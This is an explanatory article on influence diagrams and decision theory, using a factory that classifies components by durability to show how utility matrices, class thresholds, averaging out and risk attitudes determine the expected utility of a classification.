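# Influence diagrams and the expected final utility of a single classification

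## What is being chosen when an item is classified?

An influence diagram, or decision network, is a graph of a decision problem. It shows the relevant uncertain events, the decisions someone has to make, what that person knows when making each one, and what they value at the end. Analysts draw these diagrams when one choice leads to a chain of further events and choices. They use the diagram to calculate the first choice's expected final utility, which is the average value of the courses of events that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. Here, the first choice is how to classify a single item, such as a component coming off a production line.

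### The true class and the class assigned

Classifying an item means deciding which class to assign it, and the assigned class determines where the item goes next. The item's true class is a state of the world, and the person or machine making the decision is usually unsure of it. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the machine-learning library's manual, similarly separates estimating the chance of rain tomorrow from deciding whether to take an umbrella.

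In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) describes predicting a class as acting as if the item belonged to it, which can be sensible even when another class is more probable. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraud would cost it the whole amount, while refusing a legitimate transaction may only annoy a customer.

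The distinction between choosing a class and choosing an action is easy to miss when each class has its own obvious action, as when software files a photograph under "cats" or "dogs". Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers*, contrast this with medicine. A clinician who puts the probability of a disease at 70% may still do best to send the patient home if the only treatment would badly harm someone without the disease. The number of actions can also differ from the number of classes. In *Making decisions*, a chapter of Porta Mana's course notes, a company chooses among three types of advertisement for users in two income classes, and one type earns the same from either class.

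In classification the true class already holds before anyone decides. *Utilities* (2025), another chapter of those notes, compares this with a choice between walking and taking the bus. Walking raises the probability of getting wet, whereas labelling a picture "dog" does nothing to the probability that it shows a cat. One set of class probabilities therefore serves for every class one might assign. This also keeps classification clear of a long dispute in philosophy, between evidential and causal decision theory, over which probabilities to use when an act is itself evidence about the state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists the independence of acts and states as one of two conditions under which the rival definitions of expected utility agree. (What happens to the item afterwards is another matter. Whether a device breaks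 down certainly depends on which component someone put into it.)

### A factory with two kinds of component

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, tell the story of a factory that makes an electronic component. Some of the components last long and some do not, and nobody can tell which by looking. The manager wants a machine-learning classifier that takes a component's measured features and outputs 0 for long durability or 1 for short. The label decides which of two kinds of device the component goes into. The net gains per component, in an unspecified currency, are these:

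| Class assigned | True class 0 (long durability) | True class 1 (short durability) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: goes into a device that needs long durability | U_00 = 15 | U_01 = −335 |
| 1: goes into a device that needs short durability | U_10 = −35 | U_11 = 165 |

This table is the utility matrix. In U_ij, i is the assigned class and j is the true class. Short-durability components deliver more power, so a correctly assigned one earns 165 in a costly, high-end device. In a device that needs long durability, the same component causes extreme damage, and the factory loses 335 after repair costs and refunds. Long-durability components deliver less power and go into cheaper devices, where each earns 15. In the wrong device they also do some damage, but the costs are smaller and the factory loses 35.

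The utility matrix deliberately contains no probabilities. Dyrland and colleagues warn of two mistakes that come from confusing utilities with probabilities. One is to assume that correctly identifying a class must be worth a lot because the class is rare. The other is wishful thinking, where a large gain makes an event seem more likely.

### Probability and expected value

Before assigning a class, the factory knows only the component's measured features. It needs a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, which is defined as the probability that both hold divided by the probability that the second holds. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 out of 1,000 components show a certain pattern of measurements, and that 20 of those 200 have short durability. The probability of short durability given the pattern is then (20/1,000) ÷ (200/1,000) = 0.10, even though half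 of all the factory's components have short durability. Let p_1 be this probability, and let p_0 = 1 − p_1 = 0.90 be the probability of long durability given the same pattern. The arithmetic below is the same whether these numbers are read as frequencies or as degrees of belief.

Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1 that is not a probability in either sense. In their companion paper, Dyrland and colleagues tested a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on a drug-discovery problem. The probability that a molecule was active was about 40% when the forest output 0.3 and about 75% when it output 0.5. In what follows, p_1 is a proper probability, which in practice means that someone has already converted the classifier's output into one.

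The expected value of an uncertain quantity is its probability-weighted average, the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability. A component with p_1 = 0.10 that goes into class 0 brings 15 with probability 0.90 and −335 with probability 0.10, so its expected value is 13.5 − 33.5 = −20. Over a long run of such components, the factory would get an average of about −20 per component, though no single component brings exactly that amount.

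### Utility and its scale

So far the entries look like amounts of money. Decision theory uses utility, a number for how much someone prefers an outcome, and utility isn't always proportional to money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example, in which a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 or nothing, but a pauper may not, because the same sum means less to someone who already has a lot. For a factory that handles components by the thousand, a loss of 335 is presumably small beside its total funds, so money can stand in for utility. A workshop that one refund could ruin would need a different matrix.

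The best choice depends on the spacing between the utilities as well as their order. The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker who puts the probability of rain at 0.6. If "wet" has a utility of 0, "dry but carrying an umbrella" 5 and "dry with free hands" 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

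The choice of zero and unit for a utility scale doesn't affect which option is best. If every utility U is replaced by aU + b, with a greater than 0, each option's expected utility becomes a times its old value, plus b, because the probabilities add up to 1. The options therefore keep their order, just as the warmer of two days is still warmer in Fahrenheit. Dyrland and colleagues use this to turn their factory example into a medical one. Adding 335 to each utility gives 350, 0, 300 and 500, which become the months of life that patients with one of two tumour types can expect under right and wrong diagnoses. Zero now stands for immediate death, and the choices are the same as they were for the components.

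The same freedom gives a way to find utilities where no price list exists. *Utilities* assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome in between, it uses a lottery between the best and the worst that one would accept in exchange for that outcome. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery is the utility. For the factory, a loss of 35 has utility 0.6, since 0.6 × 165 − 0.4 × 335 = −35. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences among lotteries obey certain axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the person does, and that this function is unique apart from its zero and unit.

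Any starting point can serve as zero, but every outcome must be measured from the same one. Elkan found this mistake in a published set of German loan data, whose cost table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The bank lends nothing in either case, so its cash flow is the same. The 1 is a forgone profit, which the table's compilers had measured from a different starting point. Elkan recommends measuring everything from the position just before the decision. For the factory, every repair and refund included in the −335 must therefore be measured from the same zero as the 15.

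### The rule and the class threshold

Decision theory's rule is to choose the class i with the highest expected utility:

choose the i that maximises Σ_j U_ij p_j

For the component with p_1 = 0.10 the two sums are

class 0: 15 × 0.90 − 335 × 0.10 = −20

class 1: −35 × 0.90 + 165 × 0.10 = −15

The factory should assign class 1 and put the component in the device for short-durability components, even though the component is nine times as likely to be long-lasting as not. Both options lose money on average, but assigning class 1 loses less. If the factory could also scrap a component at no cost, that option would add a row of zeros to the matrix and beat both.

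One argument for maximizing expected utility rests on the law of large numbers. Over many similar and independent trials, the average gain per trial is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and that trials are often not independent. These objections have much less force for a production line, though a bad batch of components would make the trials dependent. The axiomatic argument of von Neumann and Morgenstern does not need repeated trials, but it relies on axioms that some philosophers reject. The encyclopedia's later entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory and lists four main challenges to it, including risk aversion and imprecise probabilities. Standard influence diagrams assume that the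 decision maker should maximize expected utility.

With two classes the rule comes down to a cut-off. Leave U_01 as a symbol, for a reason that will appear shortly, and look for the p_1 at which the two classifications are equally good:

15(1 − p_1) + U_01 p_1 = −35(1 − p_1) + 165 p_1

Collecting the terms in (1 − p_1) on the left and those in p_1 on the right gives

50(1 − p_1) = (165 − U_01) p_1

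and so

p_1 = 50 / (215 − U_01)

This is the class threshold. Class 1 is the better choice above it, and class 0 is better below it. With U_01 = −335, the threshold is 50/550, or about 0.091, just under the 0.10 of the component above.

Treating a long-durability component as a short one loses the factory 15 − (−35) = 50. The opposite mistake loses 165 − (−335) = 500, ten times as much, so the factory should treat a component as long-durability only when long durability is more than ten times as probable as short. Only the ratio of these two differences affects the choice, which is why Elkan remarks that a two-by-two matrix has a single degree of freedom for the purpose of deciding.

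In general, the threshold is (U_00 − U_10) / (U_00 − U_10 + U_11 − U_01). This formula assumes that, for each true class, the correct label is worth more than the wrong one. If that fails for one of the classes, Elkan points out, the same label is best whatever the probability. The formula also appears in economics. *Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values* (2025) gives a version from Elliott and Lieli (2013) in which the four utilities may vary with the item's features, so each item can have its own threshold. Always picking the more probable class amounts to using a threshold of one half, which is right only when the two mistakes lose the same amount of utility. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) criticizes accuracy, the share of items that a classifier gets right, for assuming that the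 two losses are equal.

### Where the −335 comes from

U_01 stayed a symbol because it is the least straightforward entry in the matrix. Dyrland and colleagues explain that when a short-durability component ends up in the wrong device, the device breaks in a high fraction of cases, though not in all. In a high fraction of those cases the customer requires a refund, and the amount may depend on further circumstances. The −335 is an average of the losses over all these possible outcomes, so no single case need produce a loss of exactly 335. They say that decision networks, or influence diagrams, deal with such averages, but they don't break down the figure.

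The choice for a given component can depend on that average. At p_1 = 0.10, the two classifications tie when U_01 is −285. If the average had been −280, the component above should have gone into class 0. So before the factory can apply its one-line rule, someone has to reduce a branching set of breakages, refunds and later decisions to one number. How is that done, and when is one number enough?

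## How does an influence diagram represent a sequence of events and decisions?

An influence diagram represents the sequence behind the factory's −335 with nodes for the events, the decisions and the final value, connected by arrows. Each event has a table of probabilities, and the final value has a table of utilities. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes these diagrams as extensions of Bayesian networks, which are graphs of uncertain quantities whose arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. An influence diagram adds decisions and their consequences.

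### Nodes and arrows

A chance node represents an uncertain event, such as whether a device breaks. It has a list of possible states and a probability for each state given every combination of states of its parents, which are the nodes with arrows into it. A decision node represents a choice. It has a list of alternatives but no probabilities, because the decision maker picks one. A value node has a utility for each combination of its parents' states, and no arrows leave it. If there are several value nodes, the total utility is normally the sum of their utilities. Analysts usually draw chance nodes as ovals, decision nodes as rectangles and value nodes as diamonds.

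The meaning of an arrow depends on the kind of node it points to. An arrow into a value node means that the utility is a function of the state of the parent, the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a chance node means that the event's probabilities may differ with the parent's state. If every row of the event's probability table holds the same numbers, the arrow is unnecessary but not wrong.

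Leaving an arrow out commits the analyst to much more, because once the states of a chance node's parents are given, the event must be independent of every other node that is not downstream of it, whatever numbers go into the tables. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* illustrates the danger with a model that companies used for years when bidding for contracts. The model assumed that a company that knows its own bid can learn nothing more about the contract's worth from its competitors' bids. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the mistake by analyzing bids for oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico, where it had cost companies many millions of dollars. Competitors' bids do carry information, and winning the auction is itself a sign of having bid too much. A diagram shows this assumption as a missing arrow, which is easier to notice than the same assumption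 in the old model's mathematics.

An arrow into a chance node need not run from cause to effect. In Shachter's example of a fuel tank and its gauge, an arrow in either direction can represent the same probabilities. The direction matters when someone can act on the tank or the gauge, because filling the tank moves the needle but moving the needle does not fill the tank. Arrows that lead out of a decision must therefore be causal.

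An arrow into a decision node, called an informational arc, means that the decision maker will know the state at the other end when making the choice. Shachter warns against reading the arrow as showing what the decision depends on, because a good decision depends on everything in the diagram, including events that nobody will observe in time. For example, someone choosing a vacation activity cares about the weather but may know only the forecast. The diagram then has an arrow to the choice from the forecast but not from the weather.

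No path along the arrows may lead back to its starting point. For decisions, this follows from the order of time, because someone making a choice can know only what has already happened. When two quantities influence each other, as price and sales do, the analyst can draw a separate node for each quantity in each period, so that today's price affects today's sales, which affect tomorrow's price.

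### The factory as a diagram

The events and arrows in this diagram are constructed for illustration.

| Node | Kind | States or alternatives | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class | chance | 0 (long durability), 1 (short durability) | none |
| Item features | chance | patterns of measurements | true class |
| Assigned class | decision | 0, 1 | item features |
| Breakage | chance | yes, no | true class, assigned class |
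| Claim | chance | yes, no | breakage |
| Repair difficulty | chance | easy, hard | assigned class |
| Inspection | chance | looks easy, looks hard, none | claim, repair difficulty |
| Remedy | decision | refund, repair, none | claim, inspection |
| Value | value | a utility | assigned class, breakage, repair difficulty, remedy |

The true class has no parents, so its table holds only the shares of the two kinds of component in the factory's output. An arrow runs from the true class to the item features because whatever shortens a component's life also affects its measurements, and no classifier could work otherwise. The arrow from item features to assigned class is an informational arc because the factory knows the measurements when it assigns the class.

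Breakage has arrows from both the true class and the assigned class because the risk depends on which component is in which device. An arrow runs from breakage to claim because a customer can claim only if the device breaks. Repair difficulty means how hard the device would be to repair if it broke, which depends on which of the two devices it is. The assigned class determines that.

After a claim, a technician inspects the device and reports whether the damage looks easy or hard to repair. The inspection has an arrow from claim, because without a claim no inspection takes place, and one from repair difficulty, because the report depends on the actual damage, though the technician can be wrong. Claim and inspection both have informational arcs to the remedy, because the factory has received the claim and read the report by the time it chooses between a refund and a repair.

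Four arrows lead into the value. The assigned class determines what the device sells for, the remedy determines whether the factory pays for a refund or a repair, and the repair difficulty determines how much a repair costs. The arrow from breakage allows for customers whose device breaks and who never make a claim but buy elsewhere next time. If breakages without a claim cost the factory nothing, the value table will have equal entries for broken and unbroken devices when no claim is made.

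The diagram has no arrow from item features to breakage because it assumes that, given the true class and the device, the measurements have no further bearing on whether the device breaks. This is a substantial assumption that could be false. Among short-durability components, for example, those with the strangest measurements might destroy their devices sooner. A manager who assigns the same U_01 to all components relies on this assumption.

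There is also no arrow from repair difficulty to remedy. The factory has to choose a remedy based on the technician's report, so it may order a repair that turns out to be ruinous. Adding the arrow would mean that the factory always knows how hard a repair will be before it chooses.

### What the factory knows at each decision

The factory classifies first and chooses a remedy later. A standard influence diagram must have a path of arrows through all the decisions, so that their order is unambiguous. Here the path runs from the assigned class through breakage and claim to the remedy.

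Shachter sorts the chance nodes by when the decision maker learns their states. In the factory, the item features come before the classification, and the claim and the inspection come between the classification and the remedy. The true class, the breakage and the repair difficulty remain unobserved until both decisions are over. Breakage belongs in this last group because, although a claim reveals that the device broke, the factory cannot tell a working device from a broken one that its owner has thrown away when no claim arrives. The order within each group makes no difference. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a hospital admission, where the analysis can take the cost of the stay and the infections caught there in either order.

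Standard diagrams also assume no-forgetting, or perfect recall: at each decision, the decision maker remembers all earlier decisions and everything observed before them. If W_k is the group of chance nodes observed between decision d_(k−1) and decision d_k, then

parents of d_k = parents of d_(k−1), together with d_(k−1) and W_k

The remedy node therefore has two more informational arcs, one from item features and one from assigned class. Analysts omit such arcs when the no-forgetting assumption already implies them.

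Policies become long when the decision maker remembers every earlier observation and decision. A policy for classification assigns a class to each pattern of measurements, so with two patterns it has two entries. A policy for the remedy has to cover each combination of pattern, assigned class, claim and inspection report. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, but only 12 can occur, because there is a report exactly when there is a claim. The two policies together make up a strategy.

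Much of what the decision maker remembers may be irrelevant to the decision. When the factory chooses a remedy after a claim, the original measurements no longer matter, because the claim proves that the device broke, and the repair difficulty depends only on the kind of device. A complaints department that never saw the measurements could choose just as well. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) calls this weaker condition sufficient recall, meaning enough access to the past to make an optimal choice. Some diagrams don't require even sufficient recall, so that they can represent decision makers who forget or cannot communicate.

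### Compared with a decision tree

A decision tree shows the same problem by drawing every possible course of events. Each path from the root to a leaf is one end result, a complete course of events and decisions with the utility it yields. This makes trees easy to read, but they grow very fast. Shenoy (2009) points out in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* that n variables with two states each give 2^n scenarios. Fifty such variables would give more than a quadrillion. An influence diagram of the same problem has fifty nodes and a value node. Its tables can still become large, because each node's table grows with the number of its parents.

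Trees also need probabilities in the order in which the decision maker learns things, and people often know them in a different order. In Shenoy's example, a physician sees whether a patient has a symptom and then decides whether to treat. The medical knowledge runs from cause to effect:

- 10% of these patients have the disease.
- The disease produces a pathological state in 80% of those who have it, and 15% of the others have that state too.
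- The symptom appears in 70% of patients with the pathological state and 20% of those without.

The decision tree has to start with the symptom, so building it requires first calculating the symptom's probability (0.3075), the probability of the pathological state given the symptom (0.4894), and the remaining probabilities along the branches. Shenoy counts 30 arithmetic operations for this preparation when done by brute force. In the influence diagram, the original figures go directly into the tables. Arrows run from disease to pathological state to symptom, and an informational arc runs from symptom to treatment.

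The component with p_1 = 0.10 shows the same thing. Its pattern of measurements appears in 4% of short-durability components and 36% of long-durability ones, and the diagram uses these figures directly. A tree needs the overall probability of the pattern, 0.20, and the p_1 that follows from it. If the share of short-durability components falls from a half to a quarter, only the table for the true class changes in the diagram. In the tree, the probability of the pattern rises to 0.28 and p_1 drops to about 0.036, which is below the class threshold of 0.091, so the component should now go into class 0.

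This advantage is smaller than it looks for a factory with a classifier, because a well-calibrated classifier directly supplies p_1, the probability that the tree needs. The manager can draw the arrow the other way, from item features to true class, and enter p_1 in the table for the true class. *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks* (Zhang, Qi and Poole, 1993) shows a similar pair of diagrams for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, one with an arrow from rain to forecast and the other with an arrow from forecast to rain. Bayes' theorem converts either diagram into the other. The factory's arrow can run either way because the classification affects neither the durability nor the measurements.

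### Options that exist only on some branches

Trees are better when events or options exist only in some circumstances. If nobody claims, the factory has no remedy to choose, and that branch of the tree omits the choice. In an ordinary influence diagram, every node appears in every scenario with the same list of states, so inspection and remedy each need the artificial state "none". With two patterns of measurements, the states in the factory diagram can be combined in 576 ways. A tree that omits impossible combinations, and leaves out repair difficulty where there is no claim, has 80 end results.

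Bielza and colleagues discuss a larger case, in which an electric utility chooses between an advanced nuclear reactor, a conventional one and none. It can first test the components of the advanced design, and if the result is bad, the regulator will not license an advanced reactor. The decision tree has 21 scenarios, while expanding the influence diagram into a tree produces 144. To rule out the unlicensed reactor, the analyst gives it an enormous negative utility. This works, but it is a trick that treats the regulator's refusal as a very bad outcome rather than a missing option.

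Decision analysts call such problems asymmetric, and they have extended influence diagrams in several ways to handle them. *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams* (Qi, Zhang and Poole, 2013; first appeared in 1994) adds a framing function to each decision, which lists the alternatives available in each state of information. In the paper's example, a man buying a used car can have the differential tested only if he has already had the transmission tested. For the factory's remedy, the function would give "refund" and "repair" after a claim and only "none" otherwise. An algorithm then doesn't have to compare options that don't exist, and the paper's method also skips states of information that cannot arise.

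Other extensions change the tables or the drawing. Conditional distribution trees replace a node's table with a small tree that holds only the possible combinations. In sequential decision diagrams, the arrows show the order of events and carry conditions. For example, an arrow might apply only if the utility has ordered the test. *Representing and Solving Asymmetric Bayesian Decision Problems* (2013) proposes an asymmetric influence diagram with its own rules. None of these extensions fully solves the problem. Bielza and colleagues found some situations still hard to represent, such as an event that recurs a random number of times, and called for more studies comparing the methods. Two artificial states do little harm in the factory example, but a physician choosing among twenty possible tests would need a diagram too large to solve in this form.

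### Where the diagrams came from

The Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) first used influence diagrams in 1973, in work for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Bielza and colleagues, the group modeled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to find out whether more spending on intelligence would be worthwhile. Miller invented the graphical convention and Ronald Howard named it. In 1976 Howard, Miller, James Matheson and two others described it in an SRI report, *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*.

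Most later work cites a 1981 technical report by Howard and Matheson as the origin of influence diagrams. Horvitz (2005) recalls in *From the Guest Editor* that readers had trouble finding the report. The journal *Decision Analysis* published it that year as *Influence Diagrams* (2005). At first, analysts used the diagrams to set out a problem and then converted them into decision trees to do the calculations. Scott Olmsted's 1983 doctoral thesis gave a method for solving a diagram directly, and Shachter published the first such algorithm in 1986.

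Judea Pearl, who did much to develop Bayesian networks, argued in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005) that Howard and Matheson's original work lacked a formal basis for the features that make graphical models useful, such as the modular storage of probabilities and the explicit encoding of independence. Pearl thought this was why influence diagrams had only a mild influence on automated reasoning, while Bayesian networks became the focus of research. Craig Boutilier's *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence* instead describes a substantial impact, partly through the use of influence diagrams to model decision making under uncertainty. The two assessments are partly about different fields. *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling* (Smith, 1989) also closed the mathematical gap fairly early by making Howard and Matheson's results rigorous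 and more general.

The name "decision network" has had several meanings. Howard and Matheson used it for an influence diagram with a single decision maker who forgets nothing. Zhang and colleagues used it more broadly, without the no-forgetting requirement. They also gave the arrows into a decision a stricter meaning, drawing one only if the information is both available and relevant to the choice. Terho and colleagues treat the name as a synonym for "influence diagram", as is now common.

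### The probability of an end result

The tables in a diagram contain the probabilities of single events, but to calculate an expected utility we need the probabilities of whole sequences of events. These also depend on what the decision makers do, so we first fix a strategy. Each decision then behaves like a chance node whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. If the strategy is to refund whenever the damage is reported as hard to repair, then after such a report a refund has probability 1 and a repair has probability 0. Zhang and colleagues say that the strategy induces a Bayesian network.

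The probability of an end result is then a product:

P(end result) = product, over all chance nodes, of P(node's state | its parents' states)

Under a given strategy, the probability of a combination of states is the product of the conditional probabilities of its chance events if every decision in the combination is the one that the strategy prescribes. Otherwise the probability is 0. The product does not depend on the strategy, so Terho and colleagues calculate it once for each combination. The strategy then only determines which combinations remain possible.

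Suppose the factory assigns class 0 to components with the pattern of measurements above, and repairs devices whose damage looks easy. In one end result, a short-durability component shows this pattern and goes into class 0, the device breaks, the customer claims, the damage is easy to repair and looks it, and the factory repairs the device. Its probability is

P(true class 1) × P(pattern | true class 1) × P(breaks | true class 1, assigned class 0) × P(claim | breaks) × P(easy | assigned class 0) × P(looks easy | claim, easy)

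The first two factors are 0.5 and 0.04. Their product, 0.02, is the share of all components that have short durability and show the pattern. The remaining factors come from four tables that can each be filled in separately. For example, an engineer may know how often devices break, and the complaints department may know how often customers claim. With two patterns of measurements, twelve probabilities are enough for the whole diagram, given that claims follow only breakages and inspections follow only claims.

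For the entry U_01, the true class is 1 and the assigned class is 0 by definition. The first two factors therefore drop out, provided that the choice of remedy ignores the measurements. The remaining four factors, for breakage, claim, repair difficulty and inspection, give the probabilities of the end results used to calculate the −335.

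## How are the possible end results averaged into one utility?

An expected final utility is simplest to calculate when nobody has anything left to decide after the classification. Suppose for now that the factory handles every claim in the same way and at the same cost, so that only chance events follow. (A choice of remedy would add a step in which the factory picks the better one.) An entry of the utility matrix is then

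U_ij = Σ_z P(z | i, j) U(i, j, z)

where z runs over the possible end results. P(z | i, j) is the probability of end result z for an item of true class j that someone has assigned to class i, and U(i, j, z) is the utility of that end result.

### A breakdown of the −335

Dyrland and colleagues give only the average for U_01, so the numbers below are invented to reproduce it. The factory gains 15 from selling the device. A device with a short-durability component breaks with probability 0.875, and the owner of a broken device makes a claim with probability 0.8. A claim costs the factory 475. A breakage without a claim costs it 100, because the customer buys elsewhere next time.

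| End result | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breakage | 0.125 | 15 | 1.875 |
| Breakage, no claim | 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175 | 15 − 100 = −85 | −14.875 |
| Breakage and claim | 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7 | 15 − 475 = −460 | −322 |
| Total | 1 | | −335 |

The table doesn't contain p_1, the probability that the component has short durability, because U_01 is the average for components that do have short durability. The factory uses p_1 later, when it compares the two classes. It could also average everything at once. If a component with p_1 = 0.10 goes into class 0, the device keeps working with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.9125. The 0.9 is included in full because long-durability components never break the device in this example, which is also why U_00 is the full 15. The probability of a claim is 0.07, and the probability of a breakage without a claim is 0.0175. The average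 utility is 15 × 0.9125 − 460 × 0.07 − 85 × 0.0175 = −20, the same as the result from the utility matrix.

Some versions of decision theory do not require such an average inside the matrix. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best-known account of choice under uncertainty, assumes that an act and a state of the world together determine a single outcome. The state "short durability" is too coarse for this, because the device may or may not break. One could split it into finer states, such as "short durability, and would break this device". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis, Brian Skyrms and Jordan Howard Sobel each proposed another solution, in which the act and the state determine a probability for each outcome. The formula for U_ij uses this second approach.

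### Averaging one stage at a time

The same number comes out if we start with the last event and work backwards. Once the device has broken, only the claim is uncertain, and the average over its two possibilities is

0.8 × (−460) + 0.2 × (−85) = −385

Now treat −385 as the utility of a breakage and average again:

0.875 × (−385) + 0.125 × 15 = −335

The two methods agree because of the law of total expectation, according to which the average of a quantity equals the probability-weighted average of its conditional averages. If b stands for what happens to the device and c for what the customer does, then

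Σ_b P(b) [Σ_c P(c | b) U(b, c)] = Σ_b Σ_c P(b, c) U(b, c)

since P(b) × P(c | b) is the probability of both. The left side averages in stages and the right side averages over complete end results.

Howard Raiffa, who wrote an early textbook on decision analysis, called the backward step "averaging out". Shenoy applies it to the physician in the disease and symptom example. For a patient who has the symptom and receives treatment, averaging over the disease gives a utility of 7.49 if the pathological state is present and 4.10 if it is absent. The state is present with probability 0.4894 and absent with probability 0.5106, so treating such a patient has an expected utility of 5.76.

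Shachter shows how to remove a chance node from an influence diagram if the node's only arrow leads to the value node. The value table is averaged over the chance node's states, and the node's parents get arrows to the value node. If the factory's response to claims is fixed, the diagram can leave out the inspection and the remedy, and the claim has an arrow straight to the value node. Removing the claim leaves a value table that depends on the assigned class and the breakage. Removing the breakage then leaves one that depends on the assigned class and the true class. This four-entry table is the utility matrix.

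Working in stages also makes revisions easy. The −385 applies to any component that breaks this device, because the chance of a claim depends only on whether the device breaks. On average, a breakage is therefore 400 worse than no breakage, and U_01 = 15 − 400 × P(breaks). If engineers lowered the breakage probability from 0.875 to 0.75, U_01 would rise to −285, where the two classifications tie for a component with p_1 = 0.10.

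### The likeliest end result

Using only the utility of the most probable end result, instead of the average over all of them, can lead to wrong classifications. A claim follows in 70% of cases, so this method would set U_01 to −460. The class threshold would then fall from 0.091 to 50/(215 + 460), or about 0.074, and the factory would put components with p_1 between these two values in the wrong class. For example, a component with p_1 = 0.08 has an expected utility of −13 in class 0 and −19 in class 1. With U_01 = −460, the calculated utility of class 0 would be −23, so the factory would choose class 1 and lose an average of 6 on each such component.

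The shortcut can also make a choice look too good because it leaves out a serious risk. If the device broke in only 40% of cases, the most likely end result would be a working device, with a utility of 15, but the average utility would be −145.

### When utility is not proportional to money

So far utility has been the same as money, but a small workshop might mind a loss of 460 more than 4.6 times as much as a loss of 100. Analysts often represent this attitude with exponential utility:

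u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/R)

R is the risk tolerance, and the larger it is, the closer the person comes to caring only about average money. Someone with a risk tolerance of 500 is roughly indifferent to an even chance of winning 500 or losing 250. The workshop has to convert each end result into utility before averaging. With R = 500, the utilities of 15, −85 and −460 are about 0.030, −0.185 and −1.509, and their average is

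0.125 × 0.030 + 0.175 × (−0.185) + 0.7 × (−1.509) ≈ −1.085

A certain loss of about 367 has the same utility, because −500 × ln(2.085) ≈ −367. Decision analysts call this amount the certainty equivalent. The workshop would accept a certain loss of up to 367 to avoid a gamble whose average loss is 335.

The possible end results and the true class are both uncertain, so both need averaging on the utility scale. If the other three entries are certain amounts, this gives the workshop a class threshold of about 0.070. Averaging the money first and using −335 in a money matrix gives 0.091, and using −367 instead gives 0.086. The component with p_1 = 0.08 therefore belongs in class 1 at the workshop and class 0 at the factory, but both money matrices would put it in class 0 at the workshop too.

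Risk attitude can reverse much larger decisions. *Attitudes Toward Risk*, a page of SAS software documentation, describes an oil prospector who would drill a well if he considered only the average payoff, but should not drill if he has exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $700,000.

Companies must also decide whose attitude to risk to use. According to *Corporate Risk Attitudes* (2022; accepted for publication in 2003), some decision analysts assess the utility curve of the manager or business unit responsible for the decision, while others develop a single curve with senior officers and apply it to every decision the firm makes. The two approaches can lead to different values in the factory's matrix, for instance if a plant manager fears a bad quarter that the company could easily absorb.

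Certainty equivalents can be folded back stage by stage for any utility function, as long as each one represents complete end results. For the workshop, a broken device leads to −460 or −85, and the certainty equivalent of that gamble is about −404. Combining −404 at probability 0.875 with 15 at probability 0.125 gives −367 again. This works because a certainty equivalent by definition has the same utility as the gamble it replaces.

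Separate amounts along the path, such as the 15 from the sale and the later cost of a breakage, can be valued individually and then added if utility is linear or exponential. With these utility functions, adding a fixed sum to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that sum. For the workshop, the costs of a breakage alone have a certainty equivalent of −419, and adding the 15 gives the correct −404. Most other utility functions lack this property. If the workshop had 500 in hand and its utility were the logarithm of its total funds, valuing the costs first and then adding 15 would give about −441 instead of the correct figure of about −436.

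With linear or exponential utility, the certainty equivalents of uncertain amounts can be added too, if the amounts are independent. So a manager with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of 500 would accept a certain loss of 367,000 in place of 1,000 independent gambles like the one above, although the total loss from the gambles would almost certainly be between 315,000 and 355,000. No sensible manager would do that, so a tolerance of 500 is far too low for a factory that handles thousands of components.

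### What justifies replacing a branch with a number

The law of total expectation guarantees that the arithmetic is consistent. To justify valuing a whole branch of uncertain events by one number, we also need assumptions about preferences, usually the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

The axioms concern lotteries, which are lists of prizes with their probabilities. A prize can itself be a lottery. A short-durability component in the wrong device is a lottery that gives 15 with probability 0.125 and otherwise gives a second lottery, between a claim and no claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents four axioms:

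- **Completeness:** a person can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, when both come with the same alternative C.

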